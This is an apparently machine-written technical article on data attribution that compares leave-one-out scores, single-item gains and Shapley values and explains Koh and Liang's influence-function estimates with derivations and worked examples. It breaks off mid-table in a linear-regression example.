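# Leave-one-out scores and single-item gains for attributing a model's outcome to data points

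## Two ways to score a single item

Leave-one-out scores and single-item gains measure how much one piece of data contributed to a machine-learning model's outcome. The leave-one-out score is how far the outcome falls when that piece is removed from the full dataset. The single-item gain is how far the outcome rises above its level with no data when the model is given that piece alone. Both measures belong to the field of data attribution, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides into three choices: which model behaviour to explain, which units of data to credit, and how to measure each unit's influence.

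*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) gives the example of a thousand patients who each provide their medical history and whether they were ever diagnosed with heart disease. A small neural network learns from these records to predict the diagnosis, and the outcome of interest is its accuracy on a separate group of patients. Ghorbani and Zou ask how to compensate each patient. This is difficult because the network learned from all the records together, and nothing inside it divides the accuracy among the patients. Dividing it requires a comparison with the accuracy of networks trained on other sets of patients, and the result holds only for that learning algorithm, that measure of performance and those fellow patients. The same record could be worth more or less if the task were to predict the age at which heart disease begins.

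### Utility, context and the Shapley value

An item is whatever receives a score. Here it is a patient's record, but elsewhere it may be a passage in a language model's prompt, a test question or a vote. Let N be the set of all n items. The utility v(S) is the model's outcome when it has only the items in the set S, with higher values being better. Accuracy can serve as v directly. When the outcome is a loss (a measure of error), v is minus the loss, so a positive score always means that the item helps. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the same sign convention.

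Adding item i to a set S changes the utility by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This difference is the item's marginal contribution, and S is its context. The two scores use the two extreme contexts:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

single-item gain of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

Here N∖{i} is every item except i, and ∅ is the empty set. Some authors call the single-item gain a singleton score or an empty-context marginal. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists the leave-one-out score and single-item gain, respectively, as "remove individual" and "include individual" among the ways to summarise the effect of a model's input feature. Roughly, the leave-one-out score measures how necessary an item is when everything else is present, and the single-item gain measures how far the item suffices by itself. An item can easily be necessary but not sufficient, or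 the reverse.

The usual reference point for both is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. For each context size k from 0 to n−1, take the average marginal contribution of item i over all contexts with k items, and write it mᵢ(k). The Shapley value φᵢ is the plain average of these n numbers:

φᵢ = [mᵢ(0) + mᵢ(1) + … + mᵢ(n−1)] / n

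Only one context has size 0 and only one has size n−1, so mᵢ(0) is the single-item gain and mᵢ(n−1) is the leave-one-out score. These are the first and last terms of the average. For the thousand patients, each has a weight of 1/1,000, and the other 998 terms cover contexts of sizes 1 to 998. The term for k = 2 alone averages over 498,501 contexts.

Other scoring rules weight the same terms differently. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) uses adjustable weights, so that its score approaches the leave-one-out score at one extreme and, by the same formula, the single-item gain at the other. Seven of the eleven methods in the *OpenDataVal* benchmark (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combine marginal contributions in a similar way.

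In their lecture notes *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) describe the Shapley value differently, as the average amount item i adds when all the items are added one at a time in random order. The context of item i, meaning the items added before it, is then equally likely to have any size from 0 to n−1. In every order, the amounts the items add sum to v(N) − v(∅), so their Shapley values do too. Leave-one-out scores and single-item gains need not sum to this difference.

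The Shapley value is not a ground truth, however. It is the only rule that divides the total while satisfying a set of fairness conditions, such as equal credit for interchangeable items, but Kwon and Zou argue that machine learning does not need the scores to sum to the total. If an item's leave-one-out score or single-item gain differs from its Shapley value, the difference shows that the item's contribution depends on which other items are present, not that the simpler score is a wrong measure of the narrower quantity it was designed for.

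### What each score costs

Leave-one-out scores for all n items take n retrainings on n−1 items each, plus one training run on the full set as a baseline. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that these n+1 models can be trained in parallel and, if kept, reused to score the items for a new test case without further training. Single-item gains take n trainings on one item each, plus one measurement of v(∅). The number of runs is almost the same, but leave-one-out scores take far more computation if the computation for a run grows in proportion to the number of items in it. With 1,000 patient records, a single pass over the data for every model means reading 1,000,000 records for the leave-one-out scores and 1,000 for the gains.

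This advantage of the single-item gain disappears when an evaluation takes about the same amount of computation whatever the context. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such a case in online advertising in *CASI*. A language model writes five search queries for one request, the advertisements they retrieve go into a common pool, and the system observes a single reward for the whole pool. Cheng and colleagues store what each query retrieved, so they can score any subset of the queries without running the language model or the search again. Leave-one-out scores and single-item gains each take 6 evaluations, including the score of the full set, which training needs anyway. The exact Shapley value takes 31, one for every non-empty subset.

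With five items, we can try every subset. A thousand items have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, which is far too many to try, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and stop adding items to an order once the utility is close to v(N). According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this usually takes roughly n orders, or around a million training runs for the thousand patients, compared with 1,001 for leave-one-out. Even 1,001 runs are impractical for a large modern model, and much of the interest in influence functions comes from their ability to estimate the leave-one-out score without retraining.

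### The score of an empty set

The single-item gain needs a value for v(∅), the utility of a model that has received no items. Often no such model exists, so one has to choose a stand-in. Kwon and Zou use the performance of the best constant prediction. Ghorbani and Zou start from random parameters in a fast version of their method that updates the model one example at a time. Cheng and colleagues set the value to zero. The natural choice is the pretrained model if the items are fine-tuning examples, and the model's answer without the items if they are passages in a prompt.

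The choice of v(∅) has no effect on leave-one-out scores when there are at least two items. Raising v(∅) by c lowers every single-item gain by c and every Shapley value by c/n. In the heart-disease example, suppose 70% of the test patients are healthy. With most learning algorithms, a classifier trained on one patient predicts that patient's label for everyone, so its accuracy is 70% if the patient is healthy and 30% if the patient is sick. If v(∅) is the accuracy of the best constant prediction (70%), the two gains are 0 and −40 percentage points. If it is the accuracy of an untrained network that guesses at random (50%), they are +20 and −20, and if it is zero, they are +70 and +30.

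The healthy patient scores 40 points higher than the sick one each time. Shifting every score by the same amount is therefore harmless when only the ranking matters, as in many uses. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) gives detecting bad data as an example. The shift can mislead someone who reads a positive gain as proof that an item helps, and it distorts payments made in proportion to the gain. A single-item gain may also contain little information when a classifier starts with no training data. Here it depends only on the diagnosis in the patient's record.

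### Duplicates and items that need each other

Leave-one-out scores and single-item gains go wrong when items depend on one another, as two invented games with two items each show. In the first, the items are duplicates, so the utility is 0 with neither item and 1 with either or both. In the second, the items work only together, like a coded question and its key, so the utility is 1 with both and 0 otherwise. The table also includes a milder case from Cheng and colleagues, in which two advertisements worth 10 and 9 compete for one slot and the better one wins.

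| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Single-item gains | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Work only together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| One slot | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 and 9 | 1 and 0 | 5½ and 4½ |

Two items allow only two context sizes, so an item's Shapley value is the mean of its leave-one-out score and its single-item gain. This mean is ½ both for duplicates and for items that need each other, even though deleting one duplicate loses nothing and deleting one of the complementary items loses everything. The leave-one-out score correctly predicts the effect of either deletion, but a score of zero for each duplicate does not justify deleting both. The single-item gain correctly predicts what a duplicate would do alone, but choosing items by their gains would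 miss the complementary pair.

Items can behave like duplicates without being exact copies. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with a small artificial training set whose points form clusters. Removing one point from a cluster of two or more does not move the classifier's decision boundary, so each of these points has a leave-one-out score of zero. Only the one point that is alone in its cluster has a nonzero score.

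### Interactions between pairs

With more items the same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose each item has a worth of its own, aᵢ, and each pair has an interaction bᵢⱼ that comes into play whenever both members are present:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the items in S and the second over the pairs in S. A pair is redundant when bᵢⱼ is negative, meaning the two items together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and complementary when bᵢⱼ is positive. In the table, the interaction bᵢⱼ is −1 for the duplicates, +1 for the items that work only together, and −9 for the advertisements.

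Adding item i to a context S contributes aᵢ plus its interactions with the items already there. In the empty context there are none, so the single-item gain is aᵢ. In the full context all of them count, so the leave-one-out score is aᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ. In between, each possible partner appears in a share k/(n−1) of the contexts of size k, which gives

mᵢ(k) = aᵢ + [k/(n−1)] Σⱼ bᵢⱼ

This is linear in k, so its average over evenly spaced points is the mean of its two end values. The Shapley value is therefore aᵢ + ½ Σⱼ bᵢⱼ, midway between the single-item gain and the leave-one-out score. If interactions never involve more than two items, 2n+2 evaluations are enough to compute every Shapley value exactly. If there are no interactions, all three numbers are equal, so either the single-item gain or the leave-one-out score gives the Shapley value.

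The leave-one-out score minus the single-item gain is then Σⱼ bᵢⱼ, the item's total interaction with all the others. The two scores together are therefore more useful than either alone. A large negative difference means that other items can mostly replace the item's contribution, and a large positive difference means that its contribution depends on other items being present.

A gap of zero between the two scores is harder to interpret, because the gap is a sum whose parts can cancel. Suppose items x and y supply the same fact, worth 1, and x also supplies what is needed to use a third item, z, which is worth another 1. Adding x to the empty set raises the utility from 0 to 1, and removing x from the full set lowers it from 2 to 1. Both scores are therefore 1, and so is the Shapley value, as they would be if x did not interact with y or z. But x adds nothing when only y is present and 2 when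 only z is present.

Any error in v(∅) also carries over to the gap. Suppose a classifier is right half the time without data, and two independent items each add 10 percentage points. The gains and leave-one-out scores are all 10, so the gap is zero. If v(∅) is set to 0 instead of 50, the gains become 60 while the leave-one-out scores stay at 10, which makes the two independent items look heavily redundant.

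How common each sign is depends on the application. Cheng and colleagues replayed the advertising auction for all 31 non-empty subsets of the five queries and examined 11,710 pairs of queries across 1,171 requests. The interaction was negative for 64.4% of the pairs, positive for 7.4% and exactly zero for the rest. One would expect redundancy when queries compete for a limited number of slots, but there is no reason to expect the same proportions in other applications, such as steps of a proof.

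### Interactions among three or more

Any utility can be written as a sum of this kind by adding terms for groups of three or more items. A term worth d that appears only when all m members of a group are present adds nothing to each member's single-item gain, d to its leave-one-out score, and d/m to its Shapley value. The gap between the leave-one-out score and the single-item gain is therefore still the sum of all interactions that involve the item, but their midpoint no longer equals the Shapley value in general. For a group of three, the midpoint gives each member d/2 instead of d/3, which is too high if d is positive and too low if d is negative.

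Acharya and de Raaij use a parliament as an example, which shows this problem at its worst. Three parties hold three, two and one of the six seats, and a bill needs four votes. The largest party can pass it with either of the others, but the two smaller parties cannot pass it together. No party can pass the bill alone, so all three single-item gains are 0. Removing the largest party from the full set defeats the bill, but removing either of the others does not, so the leave-one-out scores are 1, 0 and 0. Both scores are therefore 0 for a small party, as is the gap between them. But its Shapley value is ⅙ (the largest party has ⅔), because its votes decide the outcome when it joins the largest party alone, a context of size one that neither score measures.

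No combination of the two scores can recover the Shapley values in general. With three items, the two scores use every possible set, but with four they leave out the six pairs. Cheng and colleagues prove that for four or more items, changing the utility of one middle-sized set changes the Shapley values but none of the numbers used to compute the two scores. With four items, raising the utility of one pair by 1 raises the Shapley value of each of its members by 1/12 and lowers that of each of the other two items by 1/12.

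### Diminishing and increasing returns

Sometimes one knows enough about the utility to say on which side each score errs. Returns diminish if an item never adds more to a larger context than to a smaller one contained in it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S ⊆ T and i is not in T

Mathematicians call such a utility submodular. The empty set lies inside every context, so the single-item gain is then at least as large as every other marginal contribution of the item. Every context lies inside N∖{i}, so the leave-one-out score is at most as large as any of them. The Shapley value is an average of the whole collection, and so

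single-item gain ≥ Shapley value ≥ leave-one-out score

Because Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the gains sum to at least that total and the leave-one-out scores to at most that total. The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, if n duplicates are worth 1 whether alone or together, the gains sum to n and the leave-one-out scores to zero. Still, the two scores bound each item's Shapley value, and computing them for all n items takes 2n+2 evaluations. If the bounds are close, there is little reason to run more.

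Under increasing returns, or supermodularity, both inequalities reverse, so the single-item gains sum to too little and the leave-one-out scores to too much. Acharya and de Raaij describe an example in which the items are points in a network and the utility of a set is the total weight of the links inside it. A set of one point contains no links, so every single-item gain is zero. A point's leave-one-out score is the total weight of its links. Since each link connects two points, it is counted twice, and the scores sum to twice the total utility.

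Large training sets mostly show diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) starts from the expectation that a point's average marginal contribution shrinks steadily towards zero as the dataset grows, at a rate that may differ between points. This steady fall is enough to give the ordering above, because the Shapley value depends only on these averages. It also means leave-one-out scores in a large training set tend to be tiny, and Kwon and Zou point out that this makes it hard to tell which points contribute more. The pattern can fail in the smallest contexts. A classifier trained only on healthy patients cannot tell sick from healthy, so the first sick patient may add far more than either kind of patient adds alone. For a model trained from scratch, it is safer to assume that the leave-one-out score lies below the Shapley value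 than that the single-item gain lies above it.

Diminishing returns can go so far that an item helps on its own but hurts when added to the others. If the auction ranks by something other than worth, the advertising slot may go to the item worth 9 even when the one worth 10 is available. The item worth 9 then has a single-item gain of 9 and a leave-one-out score of −1. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) raises the same possibility for image features, which may support the right label when few others are visible but count against it in the complete image. A score can fail to reflect the support if it gives most weight to large contexts, or the harm if it gives most weight to small ones.

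Cheng and colleagues also tested which of the two scores came closer to the Shapley value in their advertising system. They computed all scores with a fast approximate evaluator and compared them with Shapley values from the replayed auctions, using cosine similarity, where 1 means perfect agreement about the queries' relative credit. The median similarity was 0.39 for single-item gains, 0.23 for leave-one-out scores, and 0.42 for Shapley values from the same evaluator. Leave-one-out probably scored lower partly because the evaluator's agreement with the replayed auctions fell from 0.50 in the empty context to 0.13 in contexts of four queries. With a second evaluator, which reran the ranking for every subset, single-item gains and Shapley values both scored 0.60, so the 25 extra evaluations per request needed for Shapley values did not improve agreement.

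## How Koh and Liang estimated leave-one-out without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated leave-one-out scores from a single trained model instead of the n+1 models that exact scores require. They calculated the rate at which the model would change if one example's weight in training changed slightly, then extrapolated linearly to a weight of zero. This rate is the influence function, and the leave-one-out score it predicts is the influence estimate.

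### Origins in statistics

The jackknife is a statistical method that omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate from the rest, and uses the differences to judge the estimate's variance and bias. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, pointed out that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and considered the limit as the difference shrank to nothing. Suppose each of n observations has weight 1/n. Let D be the rate at which the estimate changes with one observation's weight, and D′ the rate at which D itself changes. Lowering the weight by ε then changes the estimate by

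−εD + ½ε²D′ − …

Omitting the observation means setting ε to 1/n. The leading term is then −D/n and the next is of order 1/n², so with many observations the leading term is usually enough.

Jaeckel credited Frank Hampel with naming this rate the "influence curve". Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". Both were mainly interested in how reliable an estimate is as a whole. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, studied individual data points and showed that the effect of deleting any one of them can be calculated from a single regression on the full data. In his employment data for 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 changed the coefficients most, although 1956 had the largest error relative to its expected size.

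Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, then applied the influence function to the same problem. One of their models had 10 parameters and was fitted to 24 data points. Koh and Liang adopted the formula, found a way to compute it for tens of thousands of examples and thousands of parameters, and tested it on models that violate its assumptions.

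### The derivation

A model has parameters θ, a list of p numbers, and L(z, θ) is its loss on an example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Koh and Liang assume that R has second derivatives and is strictly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. They count any penalty on large parameters as part of L.

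Now add a small extra weight ε to one training example z. The new parameters θ̂(ε) minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of p rates at which a loss changes with each parameter. The equation holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to ε. At ε = 0 this gives

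H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

where H is the Hessian of R, the p-by-p table of its second derivatives at θ̂. Solving for the rate of change gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

dL(test)/dε = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with both gradients taken at θ̂. The example z started with weight 1/n, so removing it means setting ε = −1/n. The utility here is minus the test loss, so the leave-one-out score is the test loss without z minus the test loss with it. The influence estimate is therefore

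leave-one-out score ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly example z pulls on the parameters. If the model already fits z well, the gradient is close to zero and removing z changes little. At the minimum, the pulls of all the training examples cancel, so removing one leaves the others unbalanced.

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this imbalance into a movement of the parameters. If the average loss curves steeply upwards in some direction, a small movement restores the balance. If the loss is nearly flat, the same imbalance moves the parameters much further. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. ∇L(test) then converts the movement into a change in the test loss. Even a large movement has no first-order effect if it is perpendicular to this gradient.

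Koh and Liang checked whether the formula needs all these parts by training a classifier to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values and converts the sum into a probability. The gradient for a training image is then proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. When they left this probability out, many images that barely mattered appeared highly influential. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the sign of the score depends only on whether their labels match. According to the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s.

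### Computing it without inverting the Hessian

Forming H and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so H has about 61 million entries. For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries.

Koh and Liang avoid forming H. They need only s = H⁻¹∇L(test), a list of p numbers. Because H is symmetric, the influence estimate for any training example is the inner product of its gradient with s, divided by n, so the same s can be used for all n training examples.

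Finding s means solving Hs = ∇L(test). Multiplying H by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. For a single example, computing this product takes about as long as computing one gradient and doesn't require storing H. Koh and Liang use these Hessian-vector products in two ways.

One method is conjugate gradients, which searches for the s that minimises ½sᵀHs − s·∇L(test). At the minimum, Hs = ∇L(test). Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. The exact answer can take p iterations, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

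The other is stochastic estimation. It starts from s₀ = ∇L(test) and repeats

sⱼ = ∇L(test) + sⱼ₋₁ − Hⱼsⱼ₋₁

where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. Once s stops changing on average, the two terms that differ from sⱼ₋₁ must cancel, which means Hs = ∇L(test). The recursion is only safe if no direction has a curvature above 1, so the loss may have to be scaled down first. Koh and Liang average r runs of t steps each. On MNIST, 10 runs of 5,000 steps were accurate, although these 50,000 steps are fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

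With this method, scoring all n training examples for one test example takes on the order of np + rtp operations. For MNIST, that is roughly as much computation as two passes through the data, whereas exact scores require 55,000 training runs. Each new test example requires a new s and another pass over the training gradients.

### Checks against real retraining

For logistic regression on the ten digits, Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model misclassified and estimated the influence of each of the 55,000 training images on its loss. They then removed the 500 images with the largest estimates one at a time, retraining the model each time and measuring the actual change in test loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, as they did for other test images. This is a favourable case, because the model satisfies every assumption of the derivation. Because they tested only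 the images with the largest estimates, the check could not reveal influential images for which the formula gave small estimates.

Koh and Liang also tried a small convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same filters across the whole image. It had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 iterations its training loss was still falling and curved downwards in some directions, so the parameters were not at a minimum. To correct for this, they added 0.01 to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. A correlation of 1 would mean that they lie on a straight line, but the predictions could still be consistently too large or too small.

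Koh and Liang give a reason why the formula can work before training has finished. Near a minimum, a Newton step (a jump to the lowest point of the local quadratic approximation) has two parts. The first completes the unfinished training, and the second accounts for the change in an example's weight. The first part is the same for every example, so it need not affect comparisons between them.

After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining the network from scratch. This keeps the new model close to the original solution, where a local approximation is most likely to work. A network that starts from new random weights may reach a different solution for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Later work on deep networks found much poorer agreement between the estimated and actual effects of removing an item.

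The formula failed on a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises training examples lying on the wrong side of its decision boundary or too close to it. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how far the example lies on the correct side. The graph of this loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Straight lines have no curvature, so H gets its curvature only from the penalty on large weights. H therefore does not reflect how close the training examples are to the corner, and the influence estimates were considerably too large.

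To remove the corner, Koh and Liang replaced the hinge loss with t·log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), a smooth function that approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks. They used it only to calculate influence. The classifier kept its weights, and retraining still used the original loss. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1.

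### What the estimates found

Koh and Liang also tested whether influence estimates can trace a model's errors to a fault they had introduced on purpose. They trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

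The influence estimates for one misclassified child revealed the problem. Each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned to hospital had a strongly positive score, and the three who had returned had strongly negative scores. Inspecting the coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

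The Hessian helps explain why the four children stand out. The coefficient for being a child has no effect on predictions for adults, so changing it has little effect on the total training loss. For the same reason, the straight-line approximation is less reliable here, since removing one of only four children removes much of the data that determines the coefficient. In linear regression, an example's leverage determines the size of this error. The case also shows a limit of any score for individual items. The fault came from deleting 20 other children, who receive no score because they are not in the training set.

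To test whether influence could help find mislabelled data, Koh and Liang reversed the spam labels on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails. They needed no test data, because they scored each email by its influence on its own loss, which estimates how much that loss would rise if the model were trained without the email. Checking the highest-scoring emails first found the reversed labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss or choosing at random.

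The same formula can predict the effect of altering an example, since altering it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one. Koh and Liang used it to attack an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They made invisible changes to one of its 1,800 training images, retrained its top layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. They flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two training images raised this to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Since they retrained the classifier after each change, the attack is also evidence that the slope points in a useful direction, at least when only the top layer learns.

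### The matching slope at the empty set

The influence function belongs to leave-one-out because of the weights at which it is evaluated. Give each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and let training minimise

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + Σ wᵢL(zᵢ, θ)

The first term is a penalty that holds the parameters near their starting values θ₀, and λ sets its strength. If every weight is 1, the model learns from the full set. If every weight is 0, it stays at θ₀, so v(∅) is the utility of the starting parameters. The derivation above then gives the slope of the utility with respect to wᵢ at any combination of weights:

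∇L(test)ᵀ [λI + Σ wⱼ∇²L(zⱼ)]⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix, ∇²L(zⱼ) is the Hessian of the loss on example j, and everything is taken at the parameters that those weights produce.

The leave-one-out score is the full loss of utility as wᵢ goes from 1 to 0 while the other weights stay at 1. The influence estimate replaces this with the slope at wᵢ = 1. The bracket there is n times the average Hessian H, which is where the factor 1/n in the earlier formula comes from. (The two versions differ slightly in the penalty, since Koh and Liang divide it among the examples, so that removing one also removes its share.)

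The single-item gain is the full rise in utility as wᵢ goes from 0 to 1 while the other weights stay at 0. At the start of this path the bracket contains only λI, so the slope is

(1/λ) ∇L(test, θ₀) · ∇L(zᵢ, θ₀)

This is plain gradient similarity. It is positive if moving the parameters to fit example i also improves the prediction for the test example. To first order, it equals the improvement from one small step of gradient descent on example i alone, with step size 1/λ. Computing it requires one gradient for each example and no equation solving. Without the penalty, nothing would hold the parameters in place at the empty set, and the slope would be infinite or undefined.

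A straight-line approximation is much less reliable here than at the full set. The table illustrates this with a model that has a single parameter θ. Each item is a number z with loss ½(θ − z)², the test item is the number 1, θ₀ is 0 and λ is 0.1. The table scores two items, with values 1 and 3. Each leave-one-out score assumes the item belongs to a set of 100 whose other 99 members average 0.

| Value of the item | Single-item gain | Estimate from the slope at 0 | Leave-one-out score | Estimate from the slope at 1 |
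|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | −0.992 | 30 | 0.0295 | 0.0288 |

The leave-one-out estimates are within 3% of the exact scores. The estimate of the first single-item gain is 20 times too large, which is impossible because the test loss was only 0.5 before training. The estimate for the item with the value 3 even has the wrong sign, because the slope at θ₀ only shows that the model starts off in the right direction. A model trained on that item alone moves to 2.7, well past the test value of 1.

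The difference comes from the bracket. At the full set, it contains the curvature of all 100 items, so removing one changes it by about 1% and the slope hardly varies. At the empty set, adding a single item raises it from 0.1 to 1.1. Jaeckel showed that the exact effect of deleting an observation equals the slope at some weight between its full weight and zero, so the error of the straight line depends on how much the slope varies over that range. For the same reason, predicting the effect of removing a large group of examples is riskier than predicting the effect of removing one.

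A strong penalty makes the empty-set estimate more accurate. With λ = 100, the item with the value 1 has a single-item gain of 0.0099 and an estimated gain of 0.0100. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on one example with a very small step is a similar case. But training a small model on one item takes little compute, so there is less need to approximate the single-item gain than the leave-one-out score.

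The support vector machine shows that curvature can be missing at the full set too. With the raw hinge loss, only the penalty remained in H, so the influence estimate reduced to gradient similarity at the trained parameters. The missing curvature led to overestimates, as it did in the table. Heavy damping also brings the estimate close to gradient similarity, because H⁻¹ is nearly the same in every direction when the added curvature far exceeds the real curvature.

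### When the two slopes disagree

For logistic regression that starts with all parameters at zero, every label initially has probability ½. The slope at the empty set is then x·x_test/(4λ) if the training and test images have the same label, and minus that amount otherwise. With MNIST pixels, this rule counts every 7 as helpful for a test 7. Koh and Liang showed that such a rule is wrong for many images in the full set, but it gives the right sign for single-item gains, because training on a single 7 makes the model more likely to classify any overlapping image as a 7. The 7s that are harmful in the full set are therefore helpful when each is the only training image.

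The dog and fish classifier is the opposite case. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. A classifier trained on one of those pictures alone would most likely lean towards labelling the fish a dog, so the picture would have a negative single-item gain. Its positive influence comes from its contrast with the fish images in the training set.

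The spam test would not work at the empty set. An email's influence on its own loss there is ‖x‖²/(4λ), where x is its list of word counts. This value is the same whether the email's label is right or wrong, because without other emails to compare against, the model learns a false label as easily as a true one.

### Perturbing the test example instead

Swapping the training and test examples in the influence formula doesn't change the result, because H is symmetric. So, to first order, removing z from training raises the loss on the test example by the same amount as adding the test example to training, with weight 1/n, lowers the loss on z. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked whether this also holds for real training, where neither change is infinitely small.

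Ko and colleagues first trained logistic regression with and without individual examples on three image datasets. The effects in the two directions had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.998, although the rank correlation was lower (0.73 to 0.90), partly because many effects were almost equal. In a small convolutional network, random variation between training runs was much larger than the effects of single examples. They therefore compared 30 groups of training examples in which the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 100%, and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. Such groups differ far more in quality than ordinary examples do, so this is weaker evidence about individual scores.

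Computing gradients only for the test example saves computation, because a gradient takes more work than a forward pass, in which the model only calculates its prediction. For one image model, Ko and colleagues measured up to 10.92 times the running time and 5.36 times the memory of a forward pass. Their method, Forward-INF, takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss on the test example. It then compares the loss on every training example before and after those steps, which takes two forward passes per training example. Training examples whose loss rises most receive the highest scores. Steps that lower the test loss worked about as well in their experiments, but raising the loss gives a clearer signal because a well-trained model usually has a small gradient on a familiar kind of example.

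Forward-INF takes less compute than the influence estimate, but it doesn't measure quite the same quantity. Its steps follow the plain gradient ∇L(test) instead of H⁻¹∇L(test). If the steps are small, the loss on a training example z changes in proportion to ∇L(test)·∇L(z), which is gradient similarity at the trained parameters. Ko and colleagues justify the update with an approximation that drops the curvature of the training loss, the term that separated helpful 7s from harmful ones on MNIST.

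Ko and colleagues compared Forward-INF with influence functions and with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities at several points during training. In one test, they used training images as test images and checked whether each method ranked the original first. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Forward-INF succeeded every time and took 0.3 minutes per image. The best influence-function setting succeeded 45% of the time and took 15 minutes, while TracIn never exceeded 6%. Increasing the stochastic recursion to 10,000 steps reduced the influence function's success to zero, which they attribute to errors that build up when the curvature exceeds the limit for safe convergence. TracIn failed because an inner product also increases with gradient size, so images with larger gradients in a similar direction outranked the exact copy.

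Forward-INF probably avoids this problem because its steps are large enough for the loss on the copy to rise faster than a straight line would predict. But a copy is the easiest target for this method, since the steps directly raise the loss on that same image. Ko and colleagues also tuned the step size and number of steps on images with known copies. A perfect score on this test is strong evidence that the method finds duplicates, but it does not show how well the method predicts the effect of removing an example and retraining.

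## Both scores computed exactly in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features and chooses the weights that minimize squared error. These weights solve a set of linear equations, so we can use algebra to compute both scores exactly without retraining. Comparing against the exact scores lets us distinguish mistakes in the influence estimate from mistakes caused by scoring items one at a time.

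### Three training points

Take a model with one parameter θ that predicts θx for an example with input x and label y. Training minimises θ² + Σ(y − θx)², where the first term is a penalty that holds θ near zero. The solution is

θ = Σxy / (1 + Σx²)

The training points, written (x, y), are A = (1, 1), its copy B = (1, 1), and C = (2, 0). A and B lie on the line with θ = 1, and C lies on the line with θ = 0. The test point is (1, 1), so the utility is −(1 − θ)².

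| Training set | θ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | −1 |
| A or B alone | 1/2 | −0.250 |
| C alone | 0 | −1 |
| A and B | 2/3 | −0.111 |
| C with A or B | 1/6 | −0.694 |
| A, B and C | 2/7 | −0.510 |

These six rows cover all eight subsets and give every score, along with the estimates from the slopes at the empty and full sets. B's scores are the same as A's.

| Score | A | C |
|---|---|---|
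| Single-item gain | 0.75 | 0 |
| Its estimate from the slope at the empty set | 2 | 0 |
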